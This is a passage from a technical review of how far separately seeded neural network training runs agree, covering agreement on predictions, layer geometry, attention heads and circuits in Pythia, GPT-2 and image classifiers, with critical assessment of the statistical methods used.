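Here a is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance. With four equally popular options, c is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means two runs agree on 62.5% of questions, and a κ of 0.7 means they agree on 77.5%.

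On two sets of science questions, agreement between runs peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there for the rest of training. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the peak is an artefact of all the runs initially giving the same wrong answers. They always compared the other runs with seed 0, so the 0.5 figure depends on how typical that run is.

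They also compared each run's answers with its own final answers. This agreement stayed at about 0.5 from step 1,000 to step 10,000, when it was about the same as the agreement between different runs at that step. After that, each run's answers became more like its final ones, but no more like those of other runs. Agreement with the final answers has to reach 1 because the final checkpoint is eventually compared with itself, but the agreement between runs did not have to stay flat.

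### Similar trajectories inside the models

Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes to predict seven properties of text, including part of speech, grammatical relations, named entities, sentiment and topic. Each probe took a weighted mixture of all the layers as input. The probes' scores began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then mostly levelled off, except in the smaller models. The trajectories were similar across seeds.

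They also measured the principal angles between the probes from consecutive checkpoints. These angles are small when the probes use similar directions. The angles grew until about step 1,000, stayed high until step 10,000 and shrank to around 20 degrees by the end of training. This pattern was also similar across seeds.

Their conclusion that token representations remain similar across seeds is stronger than these results support. The probe scores show that different runs make about the same amount of information available at about the same time, and the angles show that they change at about the same rate. Two runs could match on both measures while storing the information in unrelated ways, because each angle compares a run only with itself slightly earlier in training. Testing whether the activations themselves correspond requires comparing the runs directly.

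The trajectories also correlate strongly across model sizes, at 0.99 for probe scores and 0.94 for angles. These figures somewhat overstate the similarity. Each correlation joins the values for all seven properties into one series, so lasting differences between easy and hard properties raise the correlation.

### Training maps

Van der Wal and colleagues analyzed only the weights. They computed 14 statistics of each checkpoint's weights, such as their norm, variance and average singular value, then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics to summarize training. The model assigns each checkpoint to one of five states, and the sequence of states forms a "training map" of the run.

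Almost every run passed through the five states in the same order without going back. The table shows when the four transitions happened, in thousands of steps, with the spread across seeds.

| Size | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
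| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M, eight runs | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The timing is very consistent across seeds in the four smaller sizes. It varies far more at 410M, even though the table leaves out two runs that went wrong, so the consistency of the small models may not extend to larger ones. However, weight statistics can change without changing what a network computes, so the variable timing doesn't show that the eight remaining runs differed as much in function.

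### Two runs that went wrong

The two runs omitted from the table are seeds 3 and 4 at 410M. In both, training loss spiked, accuracy dropped suddenly, and the training map returned to earlier states. They skipped a transition in which the other runs' weights became smaller on average and less varied. Instead, the variation among their singular values grew, then collapsed as performance fell.

Ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how common such failures are. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. If one run in five fails, a study with three seeds has a 51% chance of including no failures. It is also unclear whether larger models fail more often. None of the 40 runs of smaller models was an outlier, but two failures scattered at random among all 50 runs would fall on the same model size 18% of the time.

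van der Wal and colleagues defined an outlier as a run whose accuracy on a task lies more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. This rule can miss failures, because bad runs inflate the standard deviation used to judge them. If two runs in ten failed equally badly and the other eight were identical, each failed run would sit at most two standard deviations from the mean, however bad the failure. A rule based on the median would avoid this. In this case the loss spikes and training maps pick out the same two runs, so the identification doesn't depend on the rule.

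Outliers also distort summaries. If eight runs score about 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and two score 0.50, the overall mean is 0.58, which is typical of neither group, and the overall standard deviation is 0.043. A paper is more informative if it reports the failed runs separately and says how many there were. Omitting them without saying so would make the recipe look more reliable than it is.

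The training maps are not yet much use for stopping a bad run early. At 410M, a regression on how many checkpoints each run spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy. But it had only ten runs to fit and four free predictors, since the five counts always add up to the same total, so even meaningless predictors would explain about 44% on average. For the smaller sizes the regression explained 75%, 64%, 41% and 3%, which is not clearly better than chance. At 410M the maps mainly distinguish the failed runs from the rest, and a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

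In the same data, runs that do well on one task also tend to do well on others. van der Wal and colleagues rescaled accuracy on four tasks to a variance of 1 across seeds and then averaged the four. The variance of this average would be about 0.25 if a run's results on different tasks were unrelated, and 1 if every run were equally good or bad on all four. It was 0.58 to 0.84 for the smaller models and 0.98 at 410M, where the two failures account for most of the variance.

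### Initial weights or data order

Van der Wal and colleagues also released six runs at 160M that separate the effects of initial weights and data order. Three keep the initial weights of the original run and change only the data order, and three keep the data order and change only the initial weights. Their main analyses cover the 50 runs in which both vary, so those analyses can't show which matters more.

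The extra runs are useful for checking whether a finding survives each kind of change, as the dip in accuracy on the name task did. They are much less useful for measuring which source produces more variation. With three runs of each kind, a standard test could detect a difference only if one source's estimated standard deviation were more than six times the other's.

### How far apart the predictions are

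Multiple-choice answers record only which option a model ranks highest. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the whole probability distribution over the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) ln[p(w)/q(w)]

The sum is over every possible next token w, and p and q are the two runs' probabilities for w. The result is 0 if the runs agree exactly and grows as they differ. They prefer this measure to the correlation between the runs' predictions because two untrained models can almost agree and still have a correlation near zero. Such models give nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, and the tiny differences between them are random.

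They used five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens of held-out text. Divergence between runs went through four phases:

| Steps | Divergence between runs | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly constant | Roughly equal probability for every token |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Overall token frequencies, with little regard to context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Context begins to matter |
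| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in the larger models | Context matters more, including text from much earlier |

The divergence can rise between steps 256 and 2,000 while the loss falls because two models can both get better while becoming less alike. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, and the next word is either "cat" or "dog" with equal probability. Two untrained models give each of the four words a probability of 0.25, so each has a loss of 1.39 and the divergence between them is 0. Later, one model gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, the other gives "cat" 0.3 and "dog" 0.6, and both give 0.05 to each of the remaining words. Each model's loss has fallen to 0.86, but the divergence between them has risen to 0.21.

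Agreement on the multiple-choice answers was also high early and then fell, but it peaked around step 1,000, when the distributions had already begun to diverge. This may be because a change in probabilities alters an answer only if it changes which option is most probable.

After step 2,000, runs of larger models converged again faster. In the smallest models, divergence mostly levelled off and ended about where it had been before training. Fehlauer and colleagues probably understate this effect of size because of the seeds they used, which were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Seed 3 at 410M is one of the two failed runs. It appears in four of the ten pairs and should, if anything, make the largest models look less alike.

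They note that the slow recovery starts when the models become better at using distant context, and suggest that induction heads may stabilize training. The only evidence for this is that the two changes happen at the same time. The learning rate also stops rising shortly before then, and they acknowledge that its warm-up may affect the phases. They also found a rise and slow fall in divergence in the MultiBERTs, but the first checkpoint saved after the start of training is at step 20,000, which is too late to show the earlier phases.

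Divergence also varied widely between words, which the average does not show. It stopped rising early and stayed fairly low for frequent tokens, but rose steeply for rare ones, on which the runs ended further apart than before training. The runs ended up agreeing more on function words such as "the" and "of" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words are also frequent, but a regression that included both frequency and word type supported a separate role for each. Agreement was strong on tokens that were very easy for the finished models to predict, but among harder tokens it varied little with difficulty.

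Different predictions imply some internal difference, because two runs with identical final activations and output matrices would give identical probabilities.

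## Agreement between runs in the geometry of whole layers

Two runs can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so equal loss does not imply equal representations. Identical predictions on every input, however, determine the final layer almost completely.

### What identical predictions guarantee

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models make identical predictions, an invertible linear map converts one model's final activations into the other's. The result covers models that compute the probability of an output y as

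p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the final activation vector for input x, g(y) is the output matrix's row for y, and the sum runs over every possible output y′. Most language models and image classifiers have this form.

The proof is short. For any two tokens a and b, the sum cancels in the ratio of their probabilities:

ln[p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b))

If a second model, with functions f* and g*, gives the same probabilities, then f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) must equal f*(x)·(g*(a) − g*(b)). Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. If the layer has M units, M suitable pairs are enough to solve for the activations:

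f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L*ᵀ f*(x)

The columns of L are the M differences g(a) − g(b), and the columns of L* are the corresponding differences in the second model. The matrix in front of f*(x) doesn't depend on the input, so the same linear map works for every input.

The theorem requires the M differences to be linearly independent in both models, which takes at least M + 1 possible outputs. Pythia-160M has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens for 768 units. A classifier with ten classes and a final layer of 512 units has too few, because it would need at least 513.

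Even when the theorem applies, the linear map may stretch some directions more than others. Two final layers related by such a map would have a perfect canonical correlation, but their linear CKA could be well below 1. The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 using SVCCA and found that the final layers were more alike across models than any of the three earlier layers they tested, as they had expected.

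### Nearly identical predictions are not enough

Real runs never make exactly the same predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that the guarantee fails if the predictions are only close in KL divergence. This is because KL divergence gives little weight to outputs to which both models assign low probability, while the equations above weight all outputs equally.

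For example, suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.998 to the right token, 0.0019 to a wrong token a, and 0.0001 to another wrong token b. A second model swaps the probabilities of a and b. Both models have a loss of 0.002 on this input, and the KL divergence between them is only 0.005. But the log of the ratio of a's probability to b's is 2.9 in the first model and −2.9 in the second. If the models have the same output matrix, the projections of their activations onto g(a) − g(b) must have opposite signs.

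Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose final activations have no linear relationship, then lengthen the output vectors, which makes both models more confident. In their simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. On data with one correct label per input, two models can therefore both get arbitrarily close to zero loss and still have dissimilar final layers. Ordinary text often allows several next tokens, so a good language model can't be that confident everywhere. However, most tokens are implausible in any given context, so the final layers of good language models can still differ in this way to some extent.

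They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 several times with a final layer of just two units. Two of these runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. The cluster of truck images lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in the other. Although their losses were nearly equal, the runs made different predictions, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 between them. Two units are very few for ten classes, and the order of the clusters may matter less in a layer of normal width.

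Two models must have similar final layers if their predictions are close enough under a stricter measure. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on log probabilities, rescaled so that unlikely outputs count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the final layers, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units in the layer. For a layer of 768 units, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.00065. Even the predictions of the two-unit CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to apply.

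### Networks that generalise, and wider networks

Theory therefore allows equally good runs to have quite different representations, so how much they differ in practice has to be measured. An early study, *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), found that networks that generalised to new data ended up more alike than networks that had only memorised their training data, and that wider networks ended up more alike than narrower ones.

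The result for width may be partly an artifact, because the study used projection-weighted CCA, whose chance baseline rises with width. Later experiments avoided this problem by widening only the hidden layers and comparing final layers of a fixed size. Roeder and colleagues trained small image networks with 64 to 8,192 hidden units and compared their 64-dimensional outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 seeds at each of five widths on a toy classification task and compared layers of two units. In both experiments, wider networks were more alike.

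### Vision models agree early in training

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, found that most of the agreement between runs appears long before the networks have finished improving at their task. If networks resembled each other because a hard task has few good solutions, we would expect agreement to grow as they got better at the task.

They trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their seed, using four convolutional architectures and two datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each layer, they fitted a map from one network's activations to the other's. They then correlated the mapped activations with the real ones on images left out of the fit, so unrelated networks should score close to zero whatever their width. They fitted three kinds of map:

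- any linear map
- a rotation or reflection, which preserves all distances (the Procrustes method)
- a one-to-one matching of units

Agreement was highest in the first layers and fell with depth under all three maps. Kapoor and colleagues report that the deeper layers still scored above 0.5, which must refer to the two more flexible maps, because one-to-one matching scored as low as 0.20 in some layers. Rotations did nearly as well as unrestricted linear maps, so these runs shared much of their distance structure, which is more than the identifiability theorem guarantees even for runs with identical predictions.

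The individual units also matched to some extent. In ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, one-to-one matching scored between 0.20 and 0.72 across layers. Randomly rotating one network's activations lowered the range to between 0.15 and 0.58, so the convolutional networks had partly developed the same units and not just the same overall geometry. Rotating the activations of vision transformers left the matching score about the same, so their units showed no agreement beyond that of the overall geometry.

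Training lasted 100 passes through CIFAR-100 or 80 through ImageNet, but most of the agreement appeared during the first pass, well before accuracy peaked. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the architecture and the statistics of the images matter more than the final solution to the task. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the timing, because one pass through ImageNet contains over a million labelled images, from which a network can learn a good deal about the task. Agreement also rose early in networks trained without labels, which makes labels an unlikely cause, but those networks were also learning a task.

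One checkpoint per pass also can't show how agreement changed within the first pass. It could have risen and fallen, as it did between the predictions of Pythia runs early in training. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this gap and that their measures might miss later changes. In the earliest convolutional layers, agreement was high before training started, because even an untrained early layer computes something close to a linear function of the image. Agreement in these layers sometimes fell slightly during training.

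Agreement also depends on the images used to measure it. Kapoor and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. Early layers agreed about as well as on ordinary photographs, but later layers agreed less. In the later layers, the networks agreed least on the sets they classified poorly. A score measured on familiar inputs may therefore overstate how similar two networks are in general.

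### Thirty seeds of a grammar model

Runs of small language models can agree much less than runs of these image classifiers. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained transformers with two or four layers on strings from an artificial grammar resembling Python. They used 30 seeds for each setting and averaged linear CKA over all 435 pairs of runs.

They also tested whether a different start to training would make the runs more alike. Some models trained first on a subgrammar, a self-contained part of the full grammar, and then on the full grammar for 45 passes. The others trained only on the full grammar, for the same total number of passes. The table shows the average CKA on strings from the full grammar.

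| Layers in model | Passes on subgrammar | Attention: full grammar only | Attention: subgrammar first | MLP: full grammar only | MLP: subgrammar first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.258 | 0.281 | 0.535 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.249 | 0.303 | 0.535 | 0.511 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.249 | 0.323 | 0.469 | 0.491 |

Attention layers from runs with the same architecture, data and training method had a CKA of only about 0.25 with each other. The difference between attention and MLP layers is harder to interpret, because their chance baselines may differ.

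When models were trained on the subgrammar first, agreement between attention layers increased in all three settings, by up to 0.07. (The paper gives the last increase as 8.3%, but its values imply 30%.) The effect on MLP layers was small and inconsistent. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the first phase moves the models into a particular region of weight space, where they remain. The scores are compatible with this idea but don't test it, since CKA compares activations, not positions in weight space.

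### The same tasks in a different order

Mutlu's pairs of digit classifiers, which began with identical weights but learned the two halves of the task in opposite orders, provide a more controlled test of training history. The score for the difference that remained after shared training is

H = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂)/2

where CKA₁ compares the two networks' second convolutional layers and CKA₂ compares their next layer, which is fully connected.

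The average of 0.139 for the 16 matched pairs comes from the first checkpoint where each pair's accuracies matched. After 10,000 shared steps, the average over all 20 pairs was 0.153 (95% interval 0.144 to 0.164), which corresponds to an average CKA of about 0.85. Chance similarity could not have inflated this CKA much, because Mutlu used 2,000 test images and the layers have only 64 and 128 units.

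The networks also made different predictions despite their similar accuracy. At 10,000 steps, they misclassified about 1.4% and 1.5% of images on average but disagreed with each other on 2.7%, so most of their mistakes must have been on different images.

The difference also appeared when both early tasks contained all ten labels. In another five pairs, the two early tasks were upright digits and digits rotated by 90 degrees. The pairs' average score was 0.162 once their accuracies matched.

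Mutlu also tested one possible cause, which is that a ReLU unit stops learning whenever its input is negative. Replacing ReLU with a version that lets a weak signal through reduced the score after 50,000 steps from 0.155 to 0.115. The score fell in all five pairs, but the size of the change varied so much that a standard test gave p = 0.10.

Mutlu reports no comparison with ordinary variation between runs. Two networks that start from the same weights and learn the tasks in the same order, but with the examples in each task shuffled differently, might also end up 0.15 apart. In that case, the score would reflect how easily training paths diverge, not a lasting effect of task order. The networks are also so small that the value of 0.15 can't be applied to language models.

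### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when the models have different architectures and learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argue that text and images record the same world, and that a model which does many tasks well has few good ways to represent it.

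Researchers compare a language model with a vision model by giving one captions and the other the matching pictures, then treating each caption and its picture as the same input. In such comparisons, better language models had representations more like those of vision models, both in overall geometry and in which inputs were neighbours.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,024 pictures and captions with 204 pairs of models, taking the highest score over all pairs of layers. The widest models had eight times as many units as inputs. Two matrices of noise with that shape would have a linear CKA of about 0.89, so much of the apparent similarity could come from width alone. Gröger and colleagues therefore calibrated the scores by shuffling, which also corrects for choosing the best pair of layers. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability.

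| Measure | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together but show little sign of converging in overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. A full match between two representations implies that their neighbourhoods match, but not the reverse. The correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, so their results weaken the evidence for global convergence without ruling it out.

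### Which inputs are close, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on the numerical values of similarities. Either difference could explain why CKA lost its trend after calibration.

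To separate the two, they introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances. It links the two closest inputs in a representation, then repeatedly adds the shortest link between two groups not yet connected, until all inputs are connected. With n inputs, the result is a tree of n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that the trees of two representations have in common.

On the same 204 pairs of models, with the same kind of calibration, agreement between trees generally rose with model capability, as neighbour overlap did. Both measures were significantly above chance for every pair, and they correlated at 0.968 across pairs. You et al. conclude that convergence extends to global structure.

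However, the tree is partly a local measure. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because this is the shortest link that could connect that input to anything else. At most two inputs can share such a link, so at least half of the tree's links join nearest neighbours. The high correlation with neighbour overlap is therefore not surprising. Scoring only the remaining links, which connect separate clusters, would test global agreement better. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

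Their second test kept the shared neighbours and links the same but gave each one a weight for how well the two models agreed on its distance:

w = exp(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. A 10% difference in distance gives a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. The next table shows how much of the original calibrated score remained on average.

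| τ | Neighbour overlap | Tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as τ shrinks, so the fall alone is not evidence against convergence. But their increase with model capability also flattened, for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. It also flattened with a different definition of distance and in comparisons of language models with video models.

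The scores are roughly what we would expect if distances between shared neighbours typically differed by about 17% between models, so the models agree on these distances only approximately. Even this agreement may not be strong evidence of similarity, since distances between points in high-dimensional spaces tend to be about the same anyway.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gröger and colleagues had found that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and You and colleagues confirm this with a more controlled test. Pythia and Mamba fit the same pattern, since they had similar neighbourhoods but different overall shapes. It is still unclear how far the agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods.

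Runs that differ only in their seed may share more than this. Both papers compared finished models that differed in data, architecture and size, whereas Kapoor and colleagues compared image classifiers trained with the same recipe from different seeds. A rotation, which preserves distances, aligned two of these runs almost as well as the best linear map.

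## Agreement between runs in attention heads, circuits and features

Two runs can have similar geometry in a whole layer even if few of their neurons or attention heads have close counterparts. When people claim that a head or circuit "recurs" in another run, they may mean one of four things. Both runs may perform the same function, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. The function may appear at the same time in training. The head or circuit may be at the same depth, which is how position is compared in practice because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Or both runs may use the same components, so that each head or neuron has a counterpart that behaves the same way. In the experiments so far, runs agree more on function and timing than on depth or exact components.

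### Neurons in four image classifiers

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues ran an early test of whether the same components appear in different training runs. They trained four image classifiers on ImageNet from different initial weights, using a design based on the convolutional network AlexNet. The classifiers' accuracies on new images ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

They matched the units in each layer by their correlation across the whole validation set, in two ways. The stricter method was the usual one-to-one matching. The looser method gave each unit its most correlated partner, even if another unit already had that partner.

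Among the 96 units of the first layer, the best pairs under the looser matching method had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. All five convolutional layers had both near-perfect matches and units with no close counterpart. The average match was best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, made little difference, and seven of the eight best-matched units in the first layer kept the same partners.

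Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same purpose. If one network represents faces with six units and another with five, a one-to-one match has to pair the sixth unit with something almost unrelated. They also found that groups of units in different networks covered similar subspaces, even though the individual units within those groups differed.

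### Matching attention heads

Heads are easier to compare than neurons because their attention patterns refer to token positions, which are the same in every run. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used this to compare heads across 26 configurations of small GPT-style models. They trained 50 seeds for each configuration with 2, 4 or 8 layers and five seeds for each of the two 12-layer ones, or 1,210 runs in all. They calculated a head's stability as follows:

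1. Give two runs the same prompt and record each head's attention matrix, which contains the share of attention that each token gives to every other token.
2. Write each matrix as one long list, compute the cosine similarity between the two heads' lists, and average over 100 prompts.
3. For a head in the first run, keep its highest average similarity to any head in the same layer of the second run.
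4. Average these best matches over all the other runs.

In an 8-layer model with eight heads per layer, average head stability across runs was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. When heads could match across layers, most of the best matches were still in the same layer, but middle-layer heads often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

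The scores need a null baseline, because even unrelated heads have some similarity. Attention is never negative, and a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose one head always attends to the first token and another attends to the previous token, or to itself at the first token. Their patterns agree only for the first two tokens, so their cosine similarity over a prompt of n tokens is 2/n, which is 0.40 for five tokens and 0.04 for 50. Picking the best match among several heads raises the baseline further.

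This baseline could partly explain two findings by Bali and colleagues. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens, but a falling baseline would also lower the scores. They also found that heads within a layer resembled each other most in early and late layers, and least in the middle. If all eight heads in a layer attend in nearly the same way, each will closely match a head in another run even if it has no particular counterpart there. Researchers could check for this by comparing each head's similarity to its best match with its similarity to the other candidates.

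Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, also tended to be less stable. So Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Stability rose in the 8- and 12-layer models and in every model without MLP blocks, but changed little in shallow models with MLP blocks. Perplexity barely changed. This is good evidence that the optimizer affects the stability score, but the reason is less clear. Smaller query weights tend to spread attention more evenly, and heads that spread their attention evenly all look alike, so the score could rise without the heads taking on more consistent roles.

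Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads. This is plausible, since the contributions of individual heads could differ between runs and still add up to the same total. However, they used linear CKA for the residual stream and cosine similarity for the heads, and these scores have different baselines.

Disabling heads one at a time showed that, in later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's performance, although the correlations within each layer were small and noisy. If this holds up, some of the heads that interpretability researchers most want to explain are the least likely to recur in other training runs.

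### Similar timing, different layers

A model can identify the sense of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" by attending from "lamb" to the word before it. Rivière and Trott looked for heads that do this in nine seeds of Pythia-14M, using all 154 checkpoints. In every seed, the strongest such head changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The models' ability to separate word senses improved sharply at similar checkpoints, although their final scores differed.

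The head's layer was less consistent. It was layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest. Rivière and Trott describe this as a two-way split between seeds, but the layers are adjacent, so no intermediate position was possible. A small difference in attention could also determine which head counts as the strongest. In the main Pythia-14M run, two heads in layer 3 tracked the improvement in performance.

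The heads' function is also uncertain. Disabling them in the main run made the model worse at separating word senses, so they contribute to that task. But in the original sentences the informative word always came immediately before the ambiguous one, and the heads in this small model responded less reliably when Rivière and Trott moved the informative word or used a different part of speech. The heads may therefore share mainly a simpler function across seeds, such as attending to the previous token.

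Trott studied that simpler function directly. The score for a head on a sentence of n tokens is

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i−1)

where A(i, i−1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. Trott computed this on English stories for nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and followed the highest-scoring head in each run.

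Strong attention to the previous token appeared between about steps 512 and 2,000 at every size. A single curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. Because every run rises from a low level to a high one, a single curve could fit this well even if the runs differed modestly in timing. The shared learning-rate warm-up, which ends in the same period, could also help synchronize the runs.

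The position of these heads varied more, especially between model sizes. When Trott instead used a measure that divided attention to the previous token by attention to the token itself, the timing results stayed essentially the same but the position results changed.

Larger models developed this kind of attention earlier and reached higher peaks. Part of this difference could come from following only the highest-scoring head in each model. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24, and the highest of 384 scores will usually exceed the highest of 24 even if individual heads are no better.

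### Four seeds with similar overall organization

Runs can also share an arrangement that involves many heads. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four seeds of the two-layer, 16-head transformer that researchers had used to track the local learning coefficients of heads.

Wang and colleagues measured how each head affects the prediction of each token, using a quantity called susceptibility. They made small random changes to one head's weights and checked whether the changes that raised the overall loss also made a particular next token less likely. If so, the head normally supports that token, and if those changes made the token more likely, the head normally suppresses it. Each token in context gets 16 numbers, one per head. They then mapped the tokens using UMAP, which places tokens with similar numbers near each other.

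The maps were strikingly alike across seeds. Each was long and thin, with word endings, repeated sequences and other types of token in similar regions. The heads responsible for known functions, however, differed:

| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
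| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

The number of heads in each role is more informative than their arbitrary labels. Two of the four seeds used two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two used one of each. The agreement on layers was expected, because an induction head uses information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and these models have only two layers.

The overall shape of the maps is weaker evidence of agreement than the arrangement of tokens within them. In the first seed, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation, and all 16 heads responded in the same way along it. Any run with one such dominant direction would produce a long, thin map. The comparison between maps is also largely visual.

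All four models ended with a distinct group of spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens, which suggests that the models learned to count spaces, but this group developed differently across seeds. In seeds 1 and 2, it separated from the rest of the map during training, and in seed 1 it later rejoined. Wang and colleagues saw no such separation in seeds 3 and 4, but they mapped only four checkpoints, chosen to suit seed 1's stages of development, so they could have missed a brief one.

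### Equal accuracy with different sets of heads

A stricter comparison measures how few heads are enough to produce a model's answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested this by having models complete a sentence with whichever of two names had appeared only once. They used OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in their seed.

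Each test used two prompts with different correct answers. The model ran on the first prompt, but the outputs of some heads at the last token were replaced with those heads' outputs from the second. The replacement succeeded if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer. The tests covered all 16,384 subsets of 14 influential heads selected in each model, using 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also covered every single head and every pair among the model's 144 heads.

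The table shows the highest success rates and the smallest set of heads that succeeded more than 90% of the time. The label 10.7 means head 7 in layer 10.

| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 10.10, 8.4 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 10.7, 8.0 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 10.5, 8.7 |
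| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 10.0, 8.6 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 9.0, 8.7 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 Small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 8.10, 8.6, 7.9 |

The five seed models are more alike than the paper's title might suggest. Each needs two heads, one in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. The head numbers differ, but showing that the mechanisms differ would require comparing what the heads do. Only OpenAI's model needs three heads, and it was also trained on different data, so the extra head can't be attributed to the seed.

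At a threshold of 95%, seeds 49 and 343 need three heads, while the other three seeds still need two. But in one seed model, the number of heads needed at this threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy on the task stayed above 97%. A difference of one head between two final checkpoints might therefore be no larger than the variation within a single run.

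He and colleagues found a clearer difference in 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. Each had six hidden units and learned to report whether a binary sequence contained an odd number of ones. All of them reached 100% accuracy, but at the 90% threshold, ten needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

### How many interventions a claim needs

With real prompts, researchers can only estimate a set's success rate from a sample. To support the claim that some small set succeeds more than 90% of the time, they need enough successful replacements to rule out a rate of 90% or less. He and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of replacements:

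average number of interventions ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

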